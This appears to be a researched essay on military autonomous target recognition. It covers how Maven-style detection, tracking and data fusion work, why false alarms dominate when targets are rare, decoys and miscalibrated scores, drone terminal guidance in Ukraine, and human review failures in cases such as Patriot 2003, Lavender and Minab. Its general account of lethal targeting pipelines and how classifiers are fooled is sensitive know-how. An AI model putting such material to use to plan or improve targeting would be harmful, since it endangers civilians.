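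Autonomous target recognition (ATR), also called automatic target recognition, is software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data. An analyst may check the results before anyone acts on them, or a weapon may act on them directly.

### From an image to an alert

A camera gives the software a grid of pixels. A detector finds regions that probably contain an object and draws a box around each one. A classifier then gives each box a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.92". Developers train these programs on images in which people have drawn and labelled the boxes, adjusting the software until its boxes and labels match. The software can therefore apply only the labels those people chose.

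A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next. When a truck goes under a bridge, the tracker uses position, speed and appearance to match it to one of the vehicles coming out. It can easily confuse two white cars.

The software may then match the track with other data, such as a phone signal from the same place. If the phone's location is known only to within 50 metres, the phone could belong to anyone in several houses. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes how Maven presents combined data, based on Palantir's public demonstrations. The platform draws on more than 150 data sources, puts yellow boxes around potential targets and outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. It also proposes a weapon for each target.

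Somebody also has to set the threshold score above which the software raises an alert. In a demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, an operator turns a "detection" into a nominated target with a few mouse clicks. A detection means only that part of an image resembles the software's training examples, and calling it a target is a military and legal judgement.

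Errors can build up from one step to the next. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes targeting systems as chains of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. Suppose the software detects a vehicle correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the label, the track and the phone match are each right 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all four steps are right only 69 per cent of the time. An analyst who sees a score of 0.92 beside the vehicle may not realise that it covers only one step.

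### Rare targets and false alarms

Engineers use several measures of error for target recognition software. Recall is the share of real targets that the software flags. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets. "Accuracy" is a looser term, and often means the share of all answers that are right. By that measure, if one vehicle in 1,000 is a target, software that never flags anything is 99.9 per cent accurate.

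Suppose a drone's software examines 10,000 vehicles in a city, and 10 of them are targets. If it detects 95 per cent of targets, it flags 9 or 10 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,990 vehicles, it produces about 100 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of the vehicles it flags are targets.

| Targets among 10,000 vehicles | False alarm rate | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
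|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

The top and bottom rows describe the same software. It does badly in the city because targets are rare there, just as low starting odds weakened the evidence against the white Corolla in Kabul. In an area where half the vehicles belong to an invading army, almost every alert is correct. A maker can therefore measure recall and the false alarm rate in a test, but cannot promise a level of precision without knowing where the buyer will use the software.

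For 95 per cent of the alerts in the city to be right, the software could wrongly flag no more than one ordinary vehicle in 20,000. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms, but the software then usually misses more targets. Watching for longer helps less than one might expect, because a water tank on a pickup that looks like a rocket launcher in one frame will probably look like one in most of the 1,800 frames that a one-minute video can contain.

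### Objects, status and identity

A photograph can be enough to recognise a tank, because a tank has a distinctive shape. A fighter in civilian clothes looks like a civilian. His status depends on which group he belongs to and what he is doing for it, so it cannot be identified from his shape.

Developers could train software to find fighters using pictures of men whom the military had classed as fighters. The software would learn whatever those pictures had in common, such as men gathering at a compound or travelling in convoy. It would also learn from pictures of farmers whom analysts had wrongly classed as fighters. Using it to choose targets would automate signature strikes, which target people for their patterns of behaviour without establishing who they are.

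Public collections of test images use basic object categories. VisDrone, a widely used set of drone images from Chinese cities, has labels for pedestrians, cars, vans, bicycles and similar objects. Researchers typically count a detection as correct if its label is right and its box overlaps sufficiently with one that a person drew. A high score shows that software can find a van from the air, but not that it can determine whether the driver is a lawful target.

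*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack during the October 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. The Maven software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat was telling the truth, Maven had correctly detected a vehicle but the commander misjudged who was in it.

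Descriptions of what software has found often blur the distinction between what a camera can show and what requires other evidence. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of a book about Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, credits the system with detecting "drug boats in the Caribbean". A camera can find a fast boat with several engines, but someone needs other evidence to tell whether it is carrying drugs.

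Many of the facts that could have prevented the mistaken attacks described earlier were not in the image at all.

| Attack | What perfect object recognition could have found | The missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Takhar, 2010 | A convoy of vehicles | The suspect was campaigning in an election |
| Hawija, 2015 | A factory and some sheds | Displaced families were living around it |
| Kabul, 2021 | A white Corolla and men loading containers | The driver was an aid worker and the containers held water |
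| Tudun Biri, 2023 | A crowd at night | The villagers were celebrating a religious festival |

Neighbours, colleagues or relatives knew each of these facts. Software could use that information only if somebody had collected it and entered it in a database.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) discusses a test of knowledge from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A person knows something only if they believe it, it is true, and they would not have believed it had it been false. Software that labelled the Corolla's cargo as explosives would fail this test. The same closed containers would have produced the same pixels, and therefore the same label, if they had held water, so even a correct label would have been right by luck.

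Fighters may also conceal their status, and Devitt's examples include travelling with a child and feeding false data into intelligence networks. She imagines a drone that normally combines its own visual recognition with a human operator and outside intelligence, but loses its communications. Visual recognition alone might no longer justify an attack, and the drone might have to withdraw. This is a problem for people who want autonomous weapons mainly so that they can keep operating when an enemy jams the link to the operator.

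Identifying a particular person from the air is harder still. At 11 centimetres per pixel, the resolution of the drone camera in the earlier example, a face is one or two pixels wide, which is far too little detail for software that compares faces. So the name attached to a man on the screen usually comes from another source, such as a phone, an informant or the house he left that morning, and the software keeps that name with his track as it follows him. At the same resolution, a rifle is about eight pixels long and less than one pixel wide, much like the handle of a spade.

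Legal status can change while the person or building stays the same. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, though he may still be wearing the same uniform. The school in Minab once stood inside the perimeter of a naval compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that found a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. An old target file could have identified the compound correctly and still led to an attack on the school.

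Even a correct judgement of status may not settle whether to shoot. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, about a young Afghan girl who herded goats around his sniper team while reporting its position to the Taliban by radio. The law might have allowed the soldiers to shoot her, but they didn't consider it acceptable. Software that classified her as a child would have spared her on that basis alone, but it might have killed her if it had classified her as someone assisting the enemy.

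*Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (Aljohani, Mukkamalai and Olariu, 2024) proposes drones that would kill a "high-value" terrorist without an operator. The drone would have to abort if civilians were close to the target, but the paper lists identifying the target and checking for civilians among the unsolved challenges. It also assumes that night missions are safer because civilians, especially children, are very unlikely to be present. That may be true of a training camp, but at a house the whole family is most likely to be home at night.

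### New terrain, decoys and misleading scores

Recognition software works best on images like those it learned from. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, Manson says that early in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Maven's algorithms were not adapted to snow, tanks or the Ukrainian landscape. American staff collected more satellite images and asked technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, using pictures of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find useful targets.

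The column suited retraining because it contained many similar vehicles and analysts could confirm what they were. After a strike on a car in a remote valley, developers may have no reliable label for the image because nobody has established who was inside.

An enemy can also change conditions on purpose, by covering a vehicle with branches or putting out a decoy. In an American exercise in 2020, soldiers used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise at the same base that summer, in which software found a decommissioned tank and people confirmed the choice before a message was sent to a rocket launcher. Both were fair tests of whether software could find something shaped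 like a tank, but in a war an enemy puts out an inflatable tank to draw fire. A heat sensor might reveal that the decoy has no engine, unless the enemy has put a heater inside.

A classifier's score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only if the software is calibrated, so that about 90 of every 100 detections with that score are correct. People tend to read any score of 0.9 this way, which can make errors harder to notice. Neural networks, which most modern image recognition uses, often give scores that are too high, particularly for unfamiliar images. A classifier trained to recognise only tanks, trucks and cars may give a tractor with a plough a high score for "tank" because it has no label for tractors.

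Calibration can also fail when the objects look the same but targets become rarer. Suppose developers calibrate the software on a collection in which half the vehicles are targets. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle is a target. In a city where one vehicle in 1,000 is a target, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or less than a 1 per cent chance. Developers can correct for this, but only if they have a good estimate of how rare the targets are.

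### Maven's performance

Accounts of Maven's early performance seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that, a week into combat trials in the Middle East, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, says that in early use in Somalia more than half of the software's detections were wrong, and that special forces at first found it useless and disconnected it.

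The two figures may come from different places, but both could be true of the same software. If a video contains 100 people and vehicles, and the software flags 80 of them along with 90 bushes and shadows, its recall is 80 per cent and its precision is 47 per cent. A spokesman can quote the recall figure even though more than half of the objects flagged on the soldiers' screen are bushes and shadows.

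Later test results are no easier to interpret. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, states that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate fell elsewhere. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hindered Maven, and that its accuracy could drop below 30 per cent in deserts where the weather abruptly changes the landscape. Such low accuracy is surprising for software trained mainly on deserts. Sandstorms might explain it, but neither account describes the test images or gives the false alarm rate.

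These figures are also several years old, and the algorithms have probably improved. Most of the public figures from 2025 and 2026 measure speed instead. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency responsible for Maven's image recognition, said Maven could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's figure of 5,000 targets a day, up from 1,000 before the military added large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In her interview with Bateman, Manson says the language models speed up the surrounding work but don't find targets in images. An Army account of a 2026 exercise, DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, calls Maven a "digital spotter" that helps analysts get through thousands of hours of video.

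The faster a system identifies targets, the more the missing error rates matter. If it identified 5,000 a day and 99 per cent were correct, 50 a day would still be wrong.

The military may not have the records needed to calculate such a rate for real strikes. In February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a Central Command official said Maven had helped identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His brother said the strike had hit a parked car a few metres from him. A military spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication of AI in the targeting process, then that there was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official had described.

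A full record might show that Maven correctly identified what the aircraft hit and that al-Rawi was too close to it. But without such records, nobody can work out how often software contributes to civilian deaths or how often it prevents them. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He notes in his headline that civilian deaths rose when the military introduced it, but this is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase, since the number and location of strikes also affect the toll.

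Target recognition on board the aircraft seems to lag behind Maven's on the ground. Manson told Bateman that ATR "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the United States is developing for a possible war with China. Engineers adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships, and the algorithms sometimes succeeded in demonstrations. But they arrived late and were hard to fit to different drones, and some manufacturers preferred their own software.

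Officials told Manson that they would accept a higher risk of error at sea than in a city. If civilian ships had been given time to leave an area, nearly everything still there would be hostile, so software might only need to detect that something was present. This case matches the bottom row of the table of 10,000 vehicles, where even mediocre software has high precision. That precision depends entirely on the civilians having left, and the software would treat a fishing boat whose crew missed the warning as an enemy.

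### Software guidance on drones in Ukraine

Many of the drones that attack vehicles and soldiers in Ukraine need a continuous radio link, and jamming often breaks it as they approach the target. Some drones now carry software for the last part of the flight. The operator finds a target on the video and marks it. The software stores the target's appearance, searches for it in each new frame and steers the drone to keep it in the centre of the picture. The drone can then hit the target even if the operator has lost the video.

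Following one object for a few seconds requires much less of the software than choosing a target, because it does not have to distinguish a tank from a school bus. Manson describes drones that find and identify their own targets as much harder technology than the kind used in Ukraine, although American agencies have tested a rudimentary version there.

Makers of guidance software advertise higher hit rates, which are plausible where jamming is heavy. But a hit rate measures how often a drone reaches the object the operator marked. A direct hit on an ambulance would count as a success whether the operator mistook it for an army truck or attacked it on purpose, as Russian operators did around Kherson. The software could also lose its lock and switch to a similar vehicle nearby, which endangers civilians more on a busy road than along a trench line.

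Guidance software also reduces the operator's chance to change his mind. If jamming cuts the link 500 metres from the target and the drone is flying at 70 kilometres an hour, the software will guide it for about 25 seconds without him. He cannot turn it away from a child who comes into view, though without the software the drone would probably have crashed or missed.

A Tomahawk cruise missile has a similar limitation over a much longer distance. It flies to a target that people chose before launch, so better guidance cannot correct a wrong choice. A Tomahawk hit the school in Minab, and Livingstone reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the attack as an example of a familiar danger in semi-autonomous warfare.

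### Software that detects civilians

The same technology might prevent some deaths if armed forces used it to look for civilians. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents to suggest where it could help. Crews often concentrate on the target and miss people walking towards it, so software could monitor the rest of the picture and alert them when somebody appears. It could compare the latest image with the one staff used for their collateral damage estimate and flag changes such as two more cars outside a house. It could also warn the crew that the vehicle on the screen is probably not the one they were following earlier, or point out a red cross on a roof.

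Some evidence suggests that software can find people whom human observers overlook. Kraus reports that during one American raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. That person was presumably of interest as a threat, but an algorithm that can find a hidden fighter should also be able to find a child behind a wall, if the child is visible to the camera.

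False alarms also do much less harm in this role. Suppose civilians are near the target in 10 of 100 planned strikes, and the crew notices them in only 5. If software detects 80 per cent of those the crew misses, the number of strikes with unnoticed civilians falls from 5 to 1. With a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, it also interrupts 18 of the 90 strikes where no civilians are nearby. Only about 31 per cent of its alerts are right, which would be far too few if it were choosing whom to kill, but here the only result is that the crew takes 18 unnecessary second looks. Soldiers under fire might not be able to wait for that check, but most planned strikes could be delayed.

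The example assumes that the software detects people whom the crew could have seen but didn't. It would not detect people under a roof, like the families in west Mosul. A commander could also mistake the absence of an alert for proof that no civilians are present, and so take less care than before.

Lewis and Ilachinski apply their suggestions to the Kabul strike of 2021. An alert might have drawn attention to the child whom nobody noticed on the video, and an automatic pause could have given the crew time to respond. They also point out that the military treats visits to suspicious places as evidence against a driver but has no equivalent process for finding places that suggest he is harmless. Software could have quickly found such evidence in a database with the address of Ahmadi's employer, but only if somebody had recorded what the office was.

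Kraus reports that one member of the Maven team claimed all ten victims would have lived if the project had not been delayed in putting its software on drone cameras. Maven played no part in the strike, so nobody can test the claim directly. Pausing the strike because of the child might have saved everyone in the courtyard, but detecting her would not have shown that the driver was innocent. If the cell had still believed he was a bomber, it might have attacked him later on an empty road.

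Palantir already offers tools of this kind. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a program that searches a chosen radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other places where civilians may be. The search always includes the military's global no-strike list, and users choose what other data to add. Because the list can be out of date, Palantir's engineers suggest adding phone locations, social media posts and reports from aid workers. They say the software can also find civilians moving through an area whom staff might miss. These are the company's descriptions of its own product, without published results from real operations.

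A search of the no-strike list will miss any school the list omits, however wide the search radius. Comparing old and new satellite images might do better in a case like Minab, because the wall between the school and the naval compound was a visible change. Even without identifying the building's new use, software could have flagged that the site no longer matched the file, and an analyst could then have found out why.

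Lewis and Ilachinski present their suggestions as a starting point and do not claim to have measured any reduction in harm. They expect some risk to remain because buildings change use and civilians arrive unseen. They report that Australia's military had already tried recognition of protective symbols in the field, but mention no field trial by a military of the other tools they propose. They did not see militaries buying equipment to protect civilians, and note that militaries acquired even precision weapons to hit targets more effectively.

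## Human review of targets proposed by machines

Armed forces that use software to propose targets usually have a person accept or reject each proposal. That person can correct the software's mistakes only if they have enough time, some information the software did not use, knowledge of its usual errors, and the authority to reject a proposal.

### What a reviewer needs

The time available to review each target depends on how many people share the work. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 20 people using Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people did nothing but review for an eight-hour shift, they would have 9,600 minutes between them, which is just under ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets or less than two minutes for each of 5,000.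 A reviewer may be able to see in that time that the software has marked a shadow as a target, but would hardly have time to find out who lives in a house.

More time helps little if the reviewer only looks at the same image again. In the earlier example of a city with 10,000 vehicles, the software flagged nine or ten real targets and about 100 ordinary vehicles. Those 100 are the ordinary vehicles that look most like targets, so a water tank that the software flagged as a rocket launcher will often look like one to a person too. Suppose the reviewer approves 95 per cent of the real targets and, going by the image alone, 60 per cent of the false alarms. If he could ask somebody on the street what each vehicle was, he might approve only 5 per cent of the false alarms.

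| Kind of review | Real targets approved | Ordinary vehicles approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Same image | 9 | 60 | 13% |
| Somebody on the street | 9 | 5 | 64% |

In this example, which uses invented percentages, a human reviews every strike, but about seven in eight approvals are wrong when the reviewer sees only the image. A good analyst might do better because he could notice something the software ignores, such as a queue of people with buckets behind the truck, although he will probably have seen the label "rocket launcher" before he looks for the queue.

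The human reviewer needs to know how the software tends to fail. If he knows that it often labels tractors as tanks, he can look for furrows in the field. He can learn about these errors only if somebody finds out what earlier alerts really showed and tells him.

Reliable software can make errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review of experiments, which found that people followed wrong advice more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 99 correct proposals has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Airport security services have a similar problem, and some insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. An armed force could add known civilian sites to a reviewer's queue and count how many he approved, provided it removed the sites from the queue before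 anyone assigned a weapon.

A reviewer's authority depends partly on what happens if he hesitates. If he is in the loop, the attack cannot proceed until he approves it, but if he is only on the loop, it proceeds unless he stops it. His refusal also has to reach the person firing, and at Uruzgan the analysts' warnings did not.

Even a reviewer with full authority may not use it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgement, if any. The delegation added that people can also exercise judgement through automation. For instance, a commander might decide carefully in advance what a weapon may attack and where. That can work if the situation stays as the commander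 expected, but a reviewer is needed mainly when it does not.

### The Patriot shoot-down of 2 April 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can launch interceptors automatically. CNA describes how one Patriot battalion shot down a US Navy jet during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot units were moving north to protect American troops, who faced explicit threats of chemical attack. On 2 April 2003, two F/A-18C jets returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad flew into the area covered by a battalion near Karbala.

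An American early-warning aircraft had tracked the jets and reported them as friendly. The battalion's system also tracked them but listed them as unknown and did not link its tracks to that report. It then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area the battalion was defending. The operator ordered the firing units to switch to "operate" mode, and a few seconds later the system automatically fired on the jet, killing the pilot.

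The operator gave the order without examining the track information. Before the misclassification, the operator had also not been monitoring the available data, which included the report that the aircraft were friendly.

After the software's mistake and before the launch, a person gave an order that allowed the system to act on its own classification, but nobody checked whether the object was a missile. By the usual definitions, the operator was on the loop rather than in it, and had only a few seconds to stop the engagement.

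In the operator's defence, a real missile might have allowed no more time, and hesitation could have exposed many soldiers to a chemical warhead. But the report that the jets were friendly had been available earlier, when there was less time pressure. An operator who starts looking for information only when the alarm sounds may have no time to use it. If the system had linked the two tracks, or if somebody had compared them as the jets approached, the operator would have had a strong reason to doubt the alarm when it sounded.

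CNA identifies a problem in how people work with automatic systems and several errors of human judgement. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, add that established practice favoured the automated settings. They discuss this accident together with another Patriot shoot-down in Iraq, that of a British Tornado ten days earlier, and put the combined death toll at three. The loss of the Tornado was already evidence that the system could mistake an allied aircraft for a missile.

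### Experiments on machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement.

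Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people take such advice in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents identified whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each respondent judged ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some distinguishing features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

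People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after about 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The figure was 25 per cent for people with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI tend to trust it too much, while people who know more are aware of its limits.

The pattern fits that explanation, but changing an answer was not always a mistake, because about half the advice was correct. The respondents had also got only 53 per cent of their practice answers right, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to want help.

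In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured the two kinds of error only in the easier rounds, where respondents could check the aircraft against a guide, and only in cases where the AI disagreed with the respondent's first answer.

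| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the AI | 1,592 | 516 |
| Respondent followed wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Respondent rejected correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

These are shares of all disagreements, including those in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. The researchers estimated that, in rounds where the advice was wrong, 18 per cent of the public and 8 per cent of the cadets followed it, after allowing for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

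The researchers suggest that training made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of their practice answers right against 52 per cent for the public, although practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The public had also taken the test in 2022, before chatbots became widely familiar. The cadets were also students, and a working analyst who is tired and under pressure to deliver a target list might behave differently.

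Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of how its source was described. If an officer trusts a system because its maker calls it well tested, that trust is well calibrated only if the maker is honest.

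Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, perhaps simply because they were confident in their first answer. If software that detects civilians correctly warns that a child has walked into the picture, algorithm aversion could lead the crew to dismiss the warning and kill the child.

Automation bias may well be stronger in real targeting than in these experiments. Respondents gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, whereas someone using Maven can see a box around the potential target from the start. About half the advice in the experiment was wrong. Armed forces presumably want software that is usually right, and people check such software less. A headquarters could follow the experiment's order by having an analyst write down what he sees before showing him the label. This would take longer but would give the commander two somewhat more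 independent opinions.

The cadet study has another limit that matters for targeting, because it tested errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

### Lavender

In Gaza, the dispute over human review has centred on Lavender, an Israeli system that ranked people using data about them, such as their phone contacts. A reviewer started with a name and a score rather than an image of a possible target, such as a truck. Lavender did not recognise people in images, so it was not autonomous target recognition.

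Most of the claims about Lavender come from an April 2024 article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90 per cent correct.

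One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers also said that, early in the war, the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander.

If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. Checking their sex would remove few of them. Suppose 90 of every 100 people on the list are militants, all men, and 3 of the other 10 are women. The check would remove the 3 women and leave 7 mistakes among 97 names. It would miss a man who shares a militant's name or uses a phone that once belonged to one, both of which Abraham's sources gave as causes of error. The misidentification in Takhar in 2010 also began with a phone, and a reviewer could not have discovered in 20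 seconds that its owner was campaigning in an election.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces could attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt part of Abraham's account. In a footnote that relies on a later Washington Post article, they call the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", and attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, responsibility would lie with the commander rather than the reviewer, but the list would be no more accurate.

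Several officers gave first-hand accounts, but they spoke anonymously and may have seen only part of the process. The military's description of its rules does not show how analysts followed them under pressure. Records of how long each review took, what else the analyst consulted and how many names he rejected could settle much of the dispute, but the military has not published them. Even if every name on the list were correct, an accepted limit of 15 civilian deaths would allow heavy civilian losses.

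### The attack on the school in Minab

The most detailed account of AI and human review in 2026 concerns the American missile attack on the school in Minab on 28 February, which killed at least 123 children. Staff, not a drone crew, prepared the targets. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so reports of its findings come mainly from unnamed officials.

Some of the evidence is independent of those officials. The Washington Post (2026) and outside experts found in satellite images that separate entrances appeared at the site between mid-2015 and early 2016. Google Earth images show an outdoor play area as early as 2017.

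Few dispute that the US military used AI in its campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process information quickly but that people made the final decisions about what to attack.

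Officials familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that an intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database therefore still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises the officials' account, and The Decoder attributes a similar account of the missed note to the Los Angeles Times.

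The same officials said that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials also cited the cuts in civilian-protection staff and said that some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

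If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission, the kind that the cadet study could not test. They took the lack of a warning to mean that the file was sound, but the company did not consider such warnings its job.

None of this shows that software selected the school as a target. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame. It added that Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder, however, states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The two accounts may differ partly in wording, since a "point of interest" can become a target once somebody approves it. Neither establishes how the school got on the target list.

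The unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* hold people responsible. Semafor also explains that another reviewer might not have helped, because someone with the same outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target without comparing old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anybody asked for that comparison.

The comparison would have been feasible, at least for fixed sites. If it took half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would require 500 hours, or about a month's work for three analysts. They could have done most of it before the war, because buildings do not move and the military had had this one on file for years. A reviewer who first saw the target during the final rush would have been much less likely to catch the mistake.

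A source told Bloomberg that, after the attack came to light, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed. Such a tool would have needed recent images, or access to the system that held the analyst's note, to catch the mistake at Minab.

In September 2026, a UN-backed fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and the town of Lamerd. The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The finding concerns US responsibility for the attacks and does not settle what part AI played in them.

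An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. In October, senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report on the strike until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Other officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon's official position was that it was still under way. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, but the deadline would not start while the Pentagon considered the investigation unfinished.

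## What the drone record implies for rules on autonomous weapons

People approved the attack on the school in Minab and the drone strikes in Kabul and Gaza. This is a problem for the governments and campaigners who see human approval as the main protection against autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show that software would have made fewer mistakes.

### Lewis's argument from human error

Larry Lewis had found that drones in Afghanistan were ten times as likely as crewed aircraft to harm civilians per engagement. In 2018 he drew on American military experience to criticize the international discussion of autonomous weapons. Diplomats had by then discussed these weapons for four years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Lewis thought the discussion was too theoretical and relied too heavily on having a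 person make the final decision to fire.

Lewis's evidence is that people often get that decision wrong. At a meeting in 2017, an observer worried that an autonomous weapon would not notice that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. Lewis replied that American soldiers in Afghanistan had also killed mentally ill people who seemed threatening. In February 2010, shortly after a firefight, American snipers shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch holding what looked like a weapon. The Afghan police beside them realised afterwards that he was a local farmer. Soldiers also mistake their own side for the enemy. Friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by Lewis's count, and at Nasiriyah American aircraft killed at least ten Marines.

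Lewis contrasts these failures with NATO's changes in Afghanistan from 2009, which moved important decisions to the planning stage. He concludes that negotiators should aim to reduce mistaken attacks and consider everything that contributes to them, including planning, testing and oversight. Before a Patriot battalion shot down a US Navy jet in 2003, for instance, planners could have set up safe corridors for returning aircraft and the battalion could have consulted a higher headquarters, but a rule about who fires the weapon would not have led to either step.

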